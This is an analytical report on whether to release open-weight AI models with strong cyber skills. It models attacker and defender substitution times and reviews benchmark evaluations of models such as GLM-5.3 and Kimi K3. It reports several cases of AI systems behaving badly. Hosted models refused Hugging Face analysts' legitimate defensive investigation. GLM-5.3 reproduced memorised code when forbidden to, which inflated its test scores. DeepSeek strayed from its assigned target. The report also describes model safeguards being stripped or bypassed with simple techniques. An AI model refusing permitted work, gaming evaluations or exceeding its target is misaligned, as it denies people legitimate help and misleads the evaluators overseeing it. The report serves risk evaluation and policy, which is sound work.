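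Dafoe and his co-authors treated the balance as varying by field. Amodei's main example in Anthropic's July statement comes from biology. He fears that capable models could help someone quickly turn a virus with pandemic potential into a weapon using easily obtained materials. Defence, he says, would take years even in the best case, and he cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up Covid-19 vaccines. He gives this as a reason to doubt the open letter's claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more.

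In terms of the timing example, a vaccine is a fix that takes a very long time to roll out. Someone has to design it, test it on people, manufacture it and give it to whole populations. AI might shorten the design, but the later steps involve factories, clinics and waiting to see whether patients stay healthy. Shevlane and Dafoe say that when a virus has no vaccine, as with HIV, publishing research on how to make it has less defensive benefit.

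Attack and defence also require different knowledge in biology. A cyber defender often needs an attacker's skill at writing exploits, but a doctor can treat patients without knowing how to make a virus more contagious. Open access to that knowledge would help most defenders very little, so the main argument for open cyber models hardly applies to it.

Some evidence suggests that models help beginners with part of this work. AISI found that people without expertise were almost five times as likely to write workable instructions for recreating a virus with AI as with only the internet, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. But an attacker must still obtain the materials, carry out the instructions and produce something that spreads, and a mistake at any stage can ruin the work or infect the attacker.

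That gap is the best reply to Amodei. His conclusion depends on the attacker being quick, and laboratory work may slow attackers as much as factories slow defenders. If so, AI would speed up the planning on both sides but not the physical work. Another reply is that masks, clean indoor air and tests for unusual infections do not depend on knowing the virus in advance, so they can be prepared before an attack, much as a company can scan its code before release. A third is that AI may help develop treatments faster, and Shevlane and Dafoe accept that publication can be worthwhile where a treatment is achievable within a reasonable time.

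These replies make the size of the gap uncertain, but the two fields still differ. A software company can patch millions of machines overnight if their owners allow it, but there is no comparable way to protect millions of people from a new virus. A mistaken release in biology could also kill far more people. A rule could reasonably allow some risk in publishing a cyber model but not the same level of risk for a model with dangerous biological skills.

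Even so, weaknesses in some parts of cybersecurity are hard to fix, as in biology, and can't be patched as easily as a phone. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a researcher who in 2003 published a weakness in master-key systems that let someone with an ordinary key work out the key that opened every door. The only complete fix was to replace the locks by hand. Industrial controls and old medical devices can be nearly as hard to fix.

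Amodei wants pre-release testing to determine whether a model favours attackers. Such tests can measure how much a model helps someone write an exploit or a laboratory protocol. To judge whether attackers gain more than defenders, evaluators would also need data on how long the people at risk take to install a patch or receive a vaccine, which have to come from outside the laboratory.

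## A model of whom withholding delays

In the 100-flaws example, defenders did best when they had a strong AI model and attackers did not. That advantage ends once attackers find a substitute, and a restriction can keep the model from defenders too. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) builds on the theory of marginal risk to work out which of these effects is larger under different conditions. Its mathematical model uses illustrative inputs, so it cannot settle whether to release a real AI model, but it shows which facts the decision depends on.

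### Risk compared with what

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out six steps for measuring the marginal risk of open models against closed models or older technology such as web search. An analyst names the threat and the likely attackers, then describes the harm they already do and the defences that exist. The analyst then looks for evidence of the risk open models add, considers how easily society could defend against it, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete.

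One of their examples is using AI to find software flaws automatically. In early 2024 they judged its marginal risk low because attackers already had fuzzers and similar tools, and they knew of no case in which an attacker had successfully used an open model this way. Defenders could also use the same tools and had better access to their own systems. But the judgement assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. That assumption looks less safe since July 2026, when hosted models refused to help Hugging Face's analysts investigate an AI intruder that had been running with reduced refusals.

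The result also depends on the baseline. A model might add a great deal to what a search engine offers and almost nothing to what another open model offered a month earlier. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written by the safety organisation Concordia AI with Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.2, notes that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with any baseline. It also warns that small increases can compound. If each release adds 10% to the risk left by the one before, eight releases more than double it, but an evaluator who compares each model only with its predecessor would never see a large increase.

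Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not weigh the benefits of release against the risk, or count what society loses when a developer withholds a model. Commey's model includes both, and calculates what release adds for each group of users separately.

### Three groups and four policies

If a developer withholds a model, sophisticated attackers such as state agencies and organised criminals can steal the weights, buy access through an intermediary, use a comparable foreign model, or train a copy on the hosted model's answers. Opportunistic attackers have few resources and mostly use whatever is easy to get, so their number grows when a model becomes public. Dispersed defenders, the many independent maintainers and organisations that protect software, often lack the sophisticated attackers' alternatives.

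Commey compares four policies. Under controlled access, the developer hosts the model or admits only approved users. The defender-first window ends on a date set in advance, when the public gets the weights, with safeguards. The other two policies publish the weights immediately, either with safeguards or with minimal restrictions. These are Commey's starting values, in arbitrary units:

| Policy | Reach among defenders | Opportunistic misuse per year | Wider benefits per year | One-time loss from release |
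|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled access | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Defender-first window, before public release | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0 |
| Open weights with safeguards | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.52 |

The wider benefits include privacy, competition and not having to depend on one provider. The one-time loss represents harm that follows because nobody can recall published weights. Commey assumes that safeguards prevent 62% of opportunistic misuse and make defenders 13% less effective, but have no effect on sophisticated attackers, who can remove them.

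For each policy, the model adds up the benefits and subtracts the harm, giving less weight to later years. Part of the harm comes from opportunistic misuse. The rest depends on how far sophisticated attackers' capability exceeds the defenders', and it grows faster than that gap.

### What release adds for each group

When a model is restricted, each group eventually finds an adequate substitute after a random wait. The average wait is 1/*L* years, where *L* is the group's substitution rate. Commey starts with a rate of 0.95 for sophisticated attackers, or an average wait of just over a year, and 0.70 for defenders, or about 17 months. The rates of independent routes to a substitute add up, so if theft has a rate of 0.25 and a comparable foreign release has a rate of 0.70, the combined rate is 0.95.

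The chance that a group still has no substitute after *t* years is exp(−*Lt*). Immediate release gives the capability to everyone, but it adds nothing for a group that would have had a substitute by then anyway. The expected gain from release, measured at year *t*, is therefore

*q × exp(−Lt)*

where *q* is how useful the model is to the group. Commey sets *q* at 0.95 for defenders and 1.10 for sophisticated attackers. After one year, the calculation is:

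- Defenders gain 0.95 × exp(−0.70), or about 0.47.
- Sophisticated attackers gain 1.10 × exp(−0.95), or about 0.43.
- Opportunistic attackers, who have almost no route to a substitute, gain nearly the whole of *q*.

Release adds slightly more for defenders than for sophisticated attackers, who would more often have found a substitute on their own, but the order depends on the date chosen. With the same values, sophisticated attackers gain slightly more at six months (0.68 against 0.67), and defenders gain more after about seven months. By two years the gains shrink to 0.23 for defenders and 0.16 for sophisticated attackers, because most of both groups would have a substitute anyway.

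These figures measure capability, and the same amount of capability may do more harm in an attacker's hands than good in a defender's. The gain to opportunistic attackers also counts against release. For these reasons, Commey does not treat the defenders' lead of 0.04 as an argument for release.

Restriction gives sophisticated attackers more access time than defenders if and only if attackers have the higher substitution rate. At the starting values, immediate release would give each group the equivalent of 2.86 years of access, with later years discounted. Restriction reduces this to 2.09 years for attackers and 1.90 for defenders, so it delays both groups but costs defenders more time on average. Defenders would still find a substitute first about 42% of the time.

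Commey also gives cases in which release helps attackers more than defenders. If defenders substitute at a rate of 1.5 and sophisticated attackers at only 0.2, and the model is equally useful to both, release adds 0.82 for attackers and 0.22 for defenders after one year. Attackers can also gain more when they substitute faster than defenders, if the model is much more useful to them.

### When release overtakes control

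Release does more good, relative to control, the faster sophisticated attackers find substitutes. It adds to the harm they do only until they would have had something comparable anyway. In a simplified version of the model, where harm rises in proportion to capability, that period is a fraction *d*/(*L* + *d*) of the discounted future, where *L* is the rate at which these attackers find substitutes and *d* is the discount rate.

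Let *g* be the net gain from release on every other count, as a fraction of the harm that sophisticated attackers could do with the model. It includes better defence and the wider benefits, minus opportunistic misuse and the one-time loss. Release overtakes control once *L* exceeds

*d × (1 − g) / g*

Suppose sophisticated attackers could do 10 units of harm a year and release brings a net gain of 4 units from everything else. Then *g* is 0.4. With Commey's discount rate of 0.35, the threshold is 0.525, which corresponds to an average wait of about 1.9 years. If attackers would find a substitute sooner than that on average, release is better.

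There may be no threshold. If opportunistic misuse and the one-time loss equal or outweigh the other gains, *g* is zero or less, and control is better however quickly attackers find substitutes. If the other gains exceed the attackers' harm, release is always better.

In the extreme case, a state already has a comparable AI model, which is roughly what Brian Williamson assumes about sophisticated attackers. Withholding then does nothing to stop that state, and this section's model supports Williamson's view that withholding hurts defenders. But release is still worse than withholding if the added opportunistic misuse and the one-time loss exceed the gain to defence and the wider benefits.

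### Whether a head start works

In Commey's model, a defender-first window succeeds only if selected defenders finish putting protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. Let *m* be the rate at which defenders deploy protection, so that deployment takes 1/*m* years on average, and let *T* be the length of the window in years. The probability of success is

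*m / (m + L) × (1 − exp(−(m + L)T))*

The first part is the chance that defenders beat attackers if they have unlimited time. The second is the chance that one side finishes before the window closes.

At the starting values, *m* is 2.5, so deployment takes about five months on average. With *L* at 0.95 and a one-year window, the probability is about 0.70. If defenders are slow (*m* = 0.5) and attackers fast (*L* = 4), it is only 0.11, and an unlimited window would not raise it above 1/9.

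Lengthening a window has diminishing returns. At the starting values, a three-month window succeeds 42% of the time, a six-month window 60% and a two-year window 72%. If defenders deployed twice as fast, a six-month window would succeed about 80% of the time, more often than a two-year window at the original speed. A developer running an early-access programme would therefore probably do more good by helping its partners deploy fixes than by delaying the public launch for another year.

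The formula describes one typical deployment. It leaves out fixes that don't work and leaks from the selected defenders, both of which would lower the real figure.

### What the simulation found

At the starting values, the best policy is a defender-first window of 1.72 years, which scores −1.07 on a scale where closer to zero is better. Open weights with safeguards score −1.11, controlled access −1.46 and open weights with minimal restrictions −1.96. Commey advises against treating 1.72 years as a recommendation, because it is close to the model's two-year limit. Most of the benefit of the window's last months comes from postponing opportunistic misuse and the one-time loss, since the chance of a successful head start has nearly stopped rising by then.

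Commey then ran the model on 2,048 sets of values, varying thirteen inputs at once within chosen ranges. Open weights with safeguards were best in 43.6% of the sets, the defender-first window in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and open weights with minimal restrictions in 6.8%.

These shares measure how much of the chosen ranges each policy wins, and they are not probabilities. Commey chose the ranges to illustrate the argument and did not estimate them from data. Controlled access won 7.7% of the sets with narrower ranges and 32.3% with wider ones. Open weights with safeguards kept the largest share in all three runs, but with the widest ranges that share was only 33.4%, so a slightly different choice of ranges could put controlled access first.

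The simulation is more informative about which inputs matter. For example, the share of sets in which controlled access was best varied as follows:

| Input | Lowest quarter of its range | Highest quarter of its range |
|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers' substitution speed | 25.3% | 12.9% |
| Opportunistic misuse | 2.5% | 38.2% |
| Wider benefits of openness | 31.5% | 6.5% |
| One-time losses under controlled access, such as a breach at the provider | 25.8% | 12.7% |

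Faster substitution weakens the case for control, but opportunistic misuse and the wider benefits matter more. The number of less capable attackers who would start using a public model could therefore easily matter more than how long a restriction delays sophisticated ones, although arguments about Chinese open models focus mostly on the delay.

### Three assumptions that favour openness

Commey published the code, and discloses using GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude to develop and revise both it and the paper. The formulas in the paper do reproduce the four scores above. They can also show what happens when one starting value changes and the rest stay the same:

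| Starting values | Controlled access | Defender-first window | Open weights with safeguards | Open weights with minimal restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | −1.46 | −1.07 | −1.11 | −1.96 |
| Safeguards prevent no opportunistic misuse | −1.46 | −1.61 | −2.21 | −1.96 |
| Open weights reach only as many defenders as the window does | −1.46 | −1.24 | −1.46 | −2.30 |
| Wider benefits are equal under all policies | −1.46 | −1.57 | −1.85 | −2.87 |

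The assumption about safeguards is the most doubtful. Commey treats sophisticated and opportunistic attackers as separate groups, but both can use a copy with the safeguards removed once somebody posts one. If that happens soon after release, safeguards might prevent far less than 62% of opportunistic misuse. In the published version, the defender-first window ends with the release of safeguarded weights, so weaker safeguards make it less effective too. Controlled access does better than the window when safeguards prevent less than about 18% of opportunistic misuse.

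Commey also assumes that open weights reach every defender, which is optimistic for a very large model. Commey notes that Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 specialised AI chips for running Kimi K3. If open weights reached only 48% of defenders, the same share as the controlled-access window, releasing them immediately would be no better than the window. When Commey added delays between publication and effective use, immediate release with safeguards beat the window only if defenders put the model to use sooner than sophisticated attackers did.

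In the last row, controlled access ranks first when the extra benefits of openness, such as privacy and competition, are removed. Much of the advantage of openness at the starting values therefore comes from benefits other than better defence. Those benefits may be real, but someone arguing for open weights on security grounds alone can't rely on them.

The assumed one-time loss from release has a strong effect in the other direction. Without it, open weights with safeguards would score −0.73 and easily come first. Commey has no measurement of that loss either.

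### Other formal models of release

The closest rival is *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026), which models release as a game. An AI developer first decides how long defenders have a new model before attackers get it. Attackers and defenders then race to exploit or patch a small number of flaws, in one-week rounds. Defenders have more steps because they must build, test and ship a patch, which users then take about nine weeks to install.

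When both sides get a better model at the same time, attacks become more frequent and defenders end up hardly better off, much as in the timing example. Defenders do better when they get it first. Landolt and colleagues applied the game to the step from Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Mythos Preview and found that the best head start was about 24 weeks. They also randomly varied the models' abilities for four pairs of successive models, and early access was the best choice in 80% to 95% of the trials, depending on the pair.

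The result favoring early access is more convincing than the estimate of how long that access should last. The best window falls from 24 weeks to 12 when the game includes one software flaw instead of two. The players' abilities are estimates from five simulated experts, all run on GPT-5.1, which converted test results into weekly chances of success. The game also gives attackers no substitute for the model, so they remain a generation behind until the developer releases it.

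Commey's formula shows how much the missing substitute could matter. With Commey's deployment rate, a 168-day window succeeds about 68% of the time if there is no substitute, about 58% if sophisticated attackers have a substitution rate of 0.95, and about 37% if their rate is 4. Landolt and colleagues model the race over each flaw in more detail. They include attackers who study a patch to find the flaw it fixes, whom Commey leaves out.

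Other models concern developers' incentives. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025) predicts that a company is more likely to keep a model closed when it is well ahead of the open alternatives. In *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025), developers choose how open to be in response to rules and competition. In *Why Open Source?* (Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel, 2026), they make that choice during a race that only one can win. None of these models compares what attackers and defenders gain.

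A developer's own choice may not be the best one for society. Commey points out that a company earning money from subscriptions may restrict a model more than security requires. A company that wants others to build on its model may release it too freely, because other people bear most of the harm from misuse.

Gomes argues informally in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) that restriction without well-governed alternatives may reduce visibility more than it reduces risk, for example if attackers move from a monitored service to a foreign open-weight model. Commey's scores have no separate term for this lost visibility, and adding one would weaken the case for control a little further.

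### Six things nobody has measured

Commey lists six quantities that the model needs and that remain unmeasured:

1. How long sophisticated attackers take to get an adequate substitute by any route.
2. How long different defenders take to get one that they can legally use, and what it costs them.
3. How long defenders take to turn access to a model into tested protection that is in place.
4. How many attackers would act only because a public release made it easy, and how much harm they would do.
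5. How much more defensive work gets done when more people take part, and whether it costs less to turn a model's ability into attack or into protection.
6. How often providers' controls block legitimate defensive work, how long an exemption takes, and whether the evidence can stay in-house.

Verizon's figure of 43 days to fully patch an exploited flaw covers part of the third quantity, but not the time defenders need to find the flaw with a new model and write a fix. Hugging Face's experience is one case of the sixth. The fourth may be the most important because opportunistic misuse strongly affects the simulation, but it is hard to measure, since opportunistic attackers appear only after a release. Zhang proposes that developers describe attackers by attributes such as skill, money and available time before testing a model. That would at least clarify which attackers an estimate covers.

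For the first quantity, Commey cites AISI's July 2026 finding that leading open-weight models perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months in 2025. This gap differs from substitution time because an attacker must also be able to run the open model, and the model may not be an adequate substitute for the particular task.

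The finding also casts doubt on Commey's assumption that each group finds a substitute independently, because when a rival publishes comparable weights, everyone can download them on the same day. If a rival did so within seven months, opportunistic attackers would have a substitute too, and withholding a model would delay all three groups by at most seven months, except for anyone who could not run the rival's model. The value of withholding would then depend mostly on how many fixes defenders installed in that time.

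## Testing an open-weight model before release

The estimate that open-weight models trail hosted ones by four to seven months comes from tests of cyber skill, and developers use similar tests to decide a model's capability tier. An open-weight model is harder to test because anyone can modify it after release, so evaluators need to measure before release what modified versions could do.

### How evaluators measure cyber skill

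Most evaluators start with narrow tasks that each test one skill, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by AISI in July 2026, used 70 of the institute's 96 narrow tasks to compare new models with older ones. Eighteen of the 70 suit someone with technical training but little knowledge of security, and eight call for at least ten years' experience. Each model got five attempts at every task.

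Narrow tasks cannot show whether a model can combine its skills in a long attack, so evaluators also use simulated company networks, called cyber ranges. The 32-step attack takes place in The Last Ones, an AISI range with about 20 computers. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete the attack. Each run ends after 100 million tokens.

Other tests focus on exploits. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. A model earns credit for each stage it reaches, from crashing the browser to running an attacker's code on the computer.

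The tests that matter depend on how the developer defines its tiers. OpenAI's Critical tier requires new exploits against hardened, real-world systems, and a test that gives the model the flaw cannot show that it can produce them. Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, has a test suite, FrontierCyber, that comes closer because it requires open-ended research on real targets.

Evaluators must also decide whether to test the model with its refusals in place, removed, or both. Both tests are informative for a hosted model, since most users encounter the refusals. For an open-weight model, the result without refusals matters more because anyone with the weights can remove the refusals. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, measured how well the open-weight model GLM-5.2 resisted jailbreaks, but noted that people who host such a model themselves can bypass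 its safeguards.

Removing a model's refusals also takes few resources and leaves the model useful. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, weakened the refusals of Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, and that the altered copy still did most of its normal tasks.

### How far open models trail hosted ones

AISI's July study looked for the closed model that each open-weight model most resembled, then counted the months between their release dates.

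| Test | Open-weight model | Most similar closed model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| Narrow tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| The Last Ones | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| The Last Ones | DeepSeek V4-Pro | None (it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5) | More than 7 months |

The earlier estimate of a six-to-ten-month gap came from AISI's internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The newer estimate of four to seven months fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did much worse on the simulated network than on the narrow tasks.

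CAISI tested GLM-5.2 separately and, according to its summary, also found the model's cyber skill similar to that of Opus 4.6, which makes the four-month figure more credible. But CAISI finished on 8 July, three weeks after Z.ai published the weights, so its assessment could not have influenced the release.

The open models were also cheaper to run. AISI estimated that a full run of The Last Ones cost about $85 for either Opus model, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. On narrow tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task against GLM-5.2's $6.12, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 against DeepSeek V4-Pro's $0.28. A low price lets defenders check more code and attackers try more targets, but it is worth less if the model gets stuck, as DeepSeek V4-Pro did on the network. AISI based these figures on developers' advertised prices but ran the open models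 through other providers, so real costs may differ.

AISI says it probably underestimated the open models slightly because it did not tune its set-up to each one. It treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than narrow tasks. When a model stalls partway through a network, AISI cannot tell whether the model lacks the hacking skill for the next step or has lost track of a long job. AISI also warns that the result does not predict whether open models will match the large jump that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

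Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks to measure general ability. It found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The gap seems longer on cyber. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, also published by Epoch AI, found that GLM-5.3 performed at the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

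But other evaluators' figures for DeepSeek V4-Pro suggest the opposite. CAISI (2026) judged it about eight months behind in overall ability, while AISI's narrow tasks put it only five months behind on cyber. The choice of tests changes these estimates by several months, about as much as the gap itself. A developer should not assume that a model's general lag also applies to hacking.

The gap may also be growing again. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Tom's Hardware) reported that tighter American rules on renting chips to Chinese companies could push Chinese models up to nine months behind. American companies have also made it harder to train a model on their models' answers, which many people think Chinese developers do. The nine-month figure is a forecast, and nobody has measured a lag that long on cyber tasks since the rules changed.

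### Kimi K3 before and after release

Evaluators had eleven days between Kimi K3's launch as a hosted service and the date Moonshot AI had set for publishing the weights. UK AISI and CAISI tested the model together, and their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, published on 23 July 2026, placed it above GLM-5.2 and well below the best closed models.

On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder. Kimi K3 failed to run an attacker's code, the most serious outcome, on any of the 41 flaws, while the leading models did so on an average of 20.

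On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the leading American models. TechInformed, a technology news site, points out that the later steps take longer and need more specialised knowledge, so a model at step 17 has done less than half the work. Kimi K3 did complete the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The two institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it and gave it a way in.

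A success rate of one in ten is more useful than it sounds to an attacker with many targets, who loses little when an attempt fails. In a real network, though, a failed attempt may alert the victim, and the test range does not penalize setting off alarms.

Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this work. The way Moonshot hosted the model limited what the institutes could run, and they based their estimate of its overall cyber skill only on ExploitBench. The assessment does not describe any test of a retrained copy, although releasing the weights would let others retrain the model.

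Irregular tested a copy of Kimi K3 on its own machines. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model to solve a scenario in CyScenarioBench, a suite of multi-stage attacks. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model had scored zero on that benchmark. On FrontierCyber, Kimi K3 made progress but completed no tasks. These results put it well short of OpenAI's Critical tier.

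Moonshot published the weights on schedule. According to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*, from DeepLearning.AI, they came with software for running the model, a 47-page technical report and a licence that puts commercial conditions on companies selling access to the model.

### Downloadable but hard to run

Kimi K3 uses only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters to produce each token, a design called a mixture of experts. This reduces computation much more than it reduces memory use, because the computer has to keep all the parameters quickly accessible in case they are needed for the next token.

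The page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* on a site run with the computer maker Dell lists one compatible Dell system, a server with Nvidia's B300 data-centre chips. Few hospitals or town councils own such a server, and even fewer have the 64 or more specialised chips that Moonshot recommends.

Defenders without the hardware can pay a company to run the model for them. This gives them more independence than using a closed model, since several companies can host the same weights and a customer can switch between them. But it means sending evidence of a break-in to an outside company, which self-hosting would avoid. The host can also add its own filters. Attackers face the same hardware problem, which probably keeps some opportunistic ones away, but they can rent as well.

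Smaller models are already weakening this barrier. The Tom's Hardware article *Mistral's new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* lists GLM-5.3-Flash at 320 billion parameters, about a ninth of Kimi K3's size. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis scored GLM-5.3-Flash at 42 on its general index and Kimi K3 at 44.

GLM-5.3-Flash can do serious cyber work too. In a test by Anthropic's researchers, it was given public information about two known flaws and combined them into a working exploit. According to Kumari, this took 20 minutes of human attention and eight hours of the model's time, and cost $20.40.

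The French company Mistral released Large 4, a model with about a trillion parameters, in October. Journal du Net's *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique* reports that compressed versions run on four to eight of Nvidia's data-centre chips. That hardware is still expensive, but a bank, a government department or a criminal group with money could buy it.

### Safeguards that stay in the weights

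Filters that run outside a model aren't included in its weights, so developers have looked for protections built into the model. AISI's 2025 report *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* reviews the options and says that none offers a guarantee. Some developers have trained models to resist later tampering, but AISI found that people could undo the current methods within minutes.

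AISI thinks more highly of filtering dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. With the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, it found that filtering could be more than ten times as effective against malicious retraining as defences added after training. The filtered models lost little of their general ability. Anthropic's researchers also reported that filtering reduced harmful skills and preserved useful ones. Filtering at the scale of the web is hard, however, because filters make mistakes and can lower the quality of the remaining data. Several large developers say they have looked into filtering but have not published how well their methods work.

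The experiment with EleutherAI and Oxford concerned biological knowledge, which few users need. Filtering out knowledge of cyberattacks would hurt defenders much more. Hugging Face's analysts, for example, needed a model that could read real attack code, and one trained without any exploits would have been little help.

Filtering might also fail to remove hacking skill. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2, and noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes the company as saying that every gain came from post-training, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. A model that can already program could probably learn much of the skill this way, even if its earlier training included no exploits.

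Modular training is meant to avoid some of this problem. Anthropic and the software company AE Studio have worked on this approach, which confines sensitive knowledge to a part of the model that the developer can remove. A developer could then publish the model without its cyber module and give the full version to vetted defenders. The public version would be safer, but most defenders would get only that version and would again need approval for the skills they wanted. The separation also has to be thorough, because attackers could retrain the public version and build on any cyber knowledge left in it.

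Developers can also try to make their own model as dangerous as possible before releasing it. Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it trained one of them to do well on biology and hacking tasks, then compared the result with other models. Even after this training, the model did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which OpenAI had rated below its High tier in both fields. OpenAI counted this in favour of release.

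This kind of test measures the right thing and takes nothing away from defenders, since the public model keeps all its skills. AISI considers it a crucial step for open-weight releases. But it protects people only if the developer is willing to cancel the release when the result is bad. The result also isn't an upper limit, because someone with a better training method or more computing power may later get further than the developer did.

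Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that security partners vetted by Z.ai took part in the evaluation. Anthropic still got past the released model's safeguards with fairly simple techniques.

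Two weeks was also very little time for patching. My Big Plunge's *China's Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows* reports that Z.ai and its partners had found 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, and that only 53 were public when Z.ai announced the model. If Z.ai kept to its schedule, others could use the model to search for the same flaws long before a normal embargo of 45 or 90 days ended.

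### Where tests mislead

Memory can make a model look better at finding flaws than it is. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) describes Irregular's tests of GLM-5.3. The model refused nothing and completed 3 of 13 attack scenarios at least once. That completion result was the best Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model.

Irregular also planted flaws in open-source programs and asked the model to find them. Code that the model had memorised during training contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. A model that remembers the original program can find the planted flaw by noticing what has changed. The model repeatedly reproduced code from memory even when Irregular explicitly forbade it. Cutting off the internet does not prevent this, and closed models do it too.

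Memorization doesn't explain all of GLM-5.3's results, though. Anthropic's researchers used it to find previously unknown flaws in a browser and in device software. A Security, an Israeli company, built new web applications that no model could have seen. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that GLM-5.3 found 86% of the planted flaws per run and that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, another open-weight model, found 93%. None of the five closed models, which came from Google, xAI and OpenAI, beat either of them. The comparison did not include Anthropic's models.

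In A Security's test, a confirmed finding cost $0.81 with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and between $9.54 and $31.85 with the closed models, though these figures exclude part of the cost of a full scan. Open models do not seem to lag behind closed ones at all in this kind of work. DeepSeek was also the most likely to stray from its assigned target, which would worry a defender testing a live system more than an attacker would be worried by it.

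Refusals can badly distort a ranking. On a set of three cyber tests run by Artificial Analysis, GPT-6 Astra scored 33 and Xiaomi's open-weight MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 56. But Astra declined some of the tasks and got 0% on one test. On another, which it did attempt, it scored 37% to MiMo's 26%. The ranking is useful to a defender choosing a model because it shows what an ordinary customer can get from each one, but it is a poor guide to which model is more dangerous.

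Partial credit can also make benchmark scores misleading. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench without completing any exploit that would take control of a computer. Z.ai reports that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, against 24.4% for GLM-5.2. In Anthropic's runs of the same benchmark, GLM-5.3 produced full exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, almost as many as Mythos Preview's 56. Anyone setting a tier by a percentage score should first check what the benchmark awards points for.

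Weak tools and small budgets make models look less capable than they are. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 solved 105 ExploitGym tasks with a two-hour budget and 130, almost a quarter more, with a six-hour budget. Attackers choose their own budgets and can build better tools than an evaluator had time to build. They can also steer the model when it gets stuck, which few automated tests account for.

Evaluators also run out of hard enough tests, as AISI did with its longest narrow tasks. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that without the token limit, the best models' success rates would have been too high to calculate a time horizon.

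AISI then built Zero Energy, a much harder network with modern defences and no planted attack path. It took five months to design, build and secure, and The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that models solved it the first time AISI used it. GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run cost $168 and took 15.4 hours, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

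In some ways, Zero Energy was easier to attack than a real company's network. It had no human defenders, one important Windows protection was off, and a misconfigured router let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. AISI still calls the results a lower bound, because better tools or human guidance could have improved them.

No open-weight model has yet solved Zero Energy. GPT-6 Astra began reaching customers in early September 2026, so if open models stay four to seven months behind, one with similar skill would appear between January and April 2027. If the gap widens to nine months, it would appear in June. Both estimates assume that open models can repeat the recent jumps, and AISI says its study cannot predict whether they will.

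Some capability gains appear only after a model is released. GLM-5.2 scored 24% on ExploitBench in June 2026, and two months later Z.ai had more than doubled that score with further training on the same base. Most people lack Z.ai's resources, but other large laboratories could have tried something similar with the published weights. The June score therefore measured the model as published and gave little indication of how capable it could become with further training.

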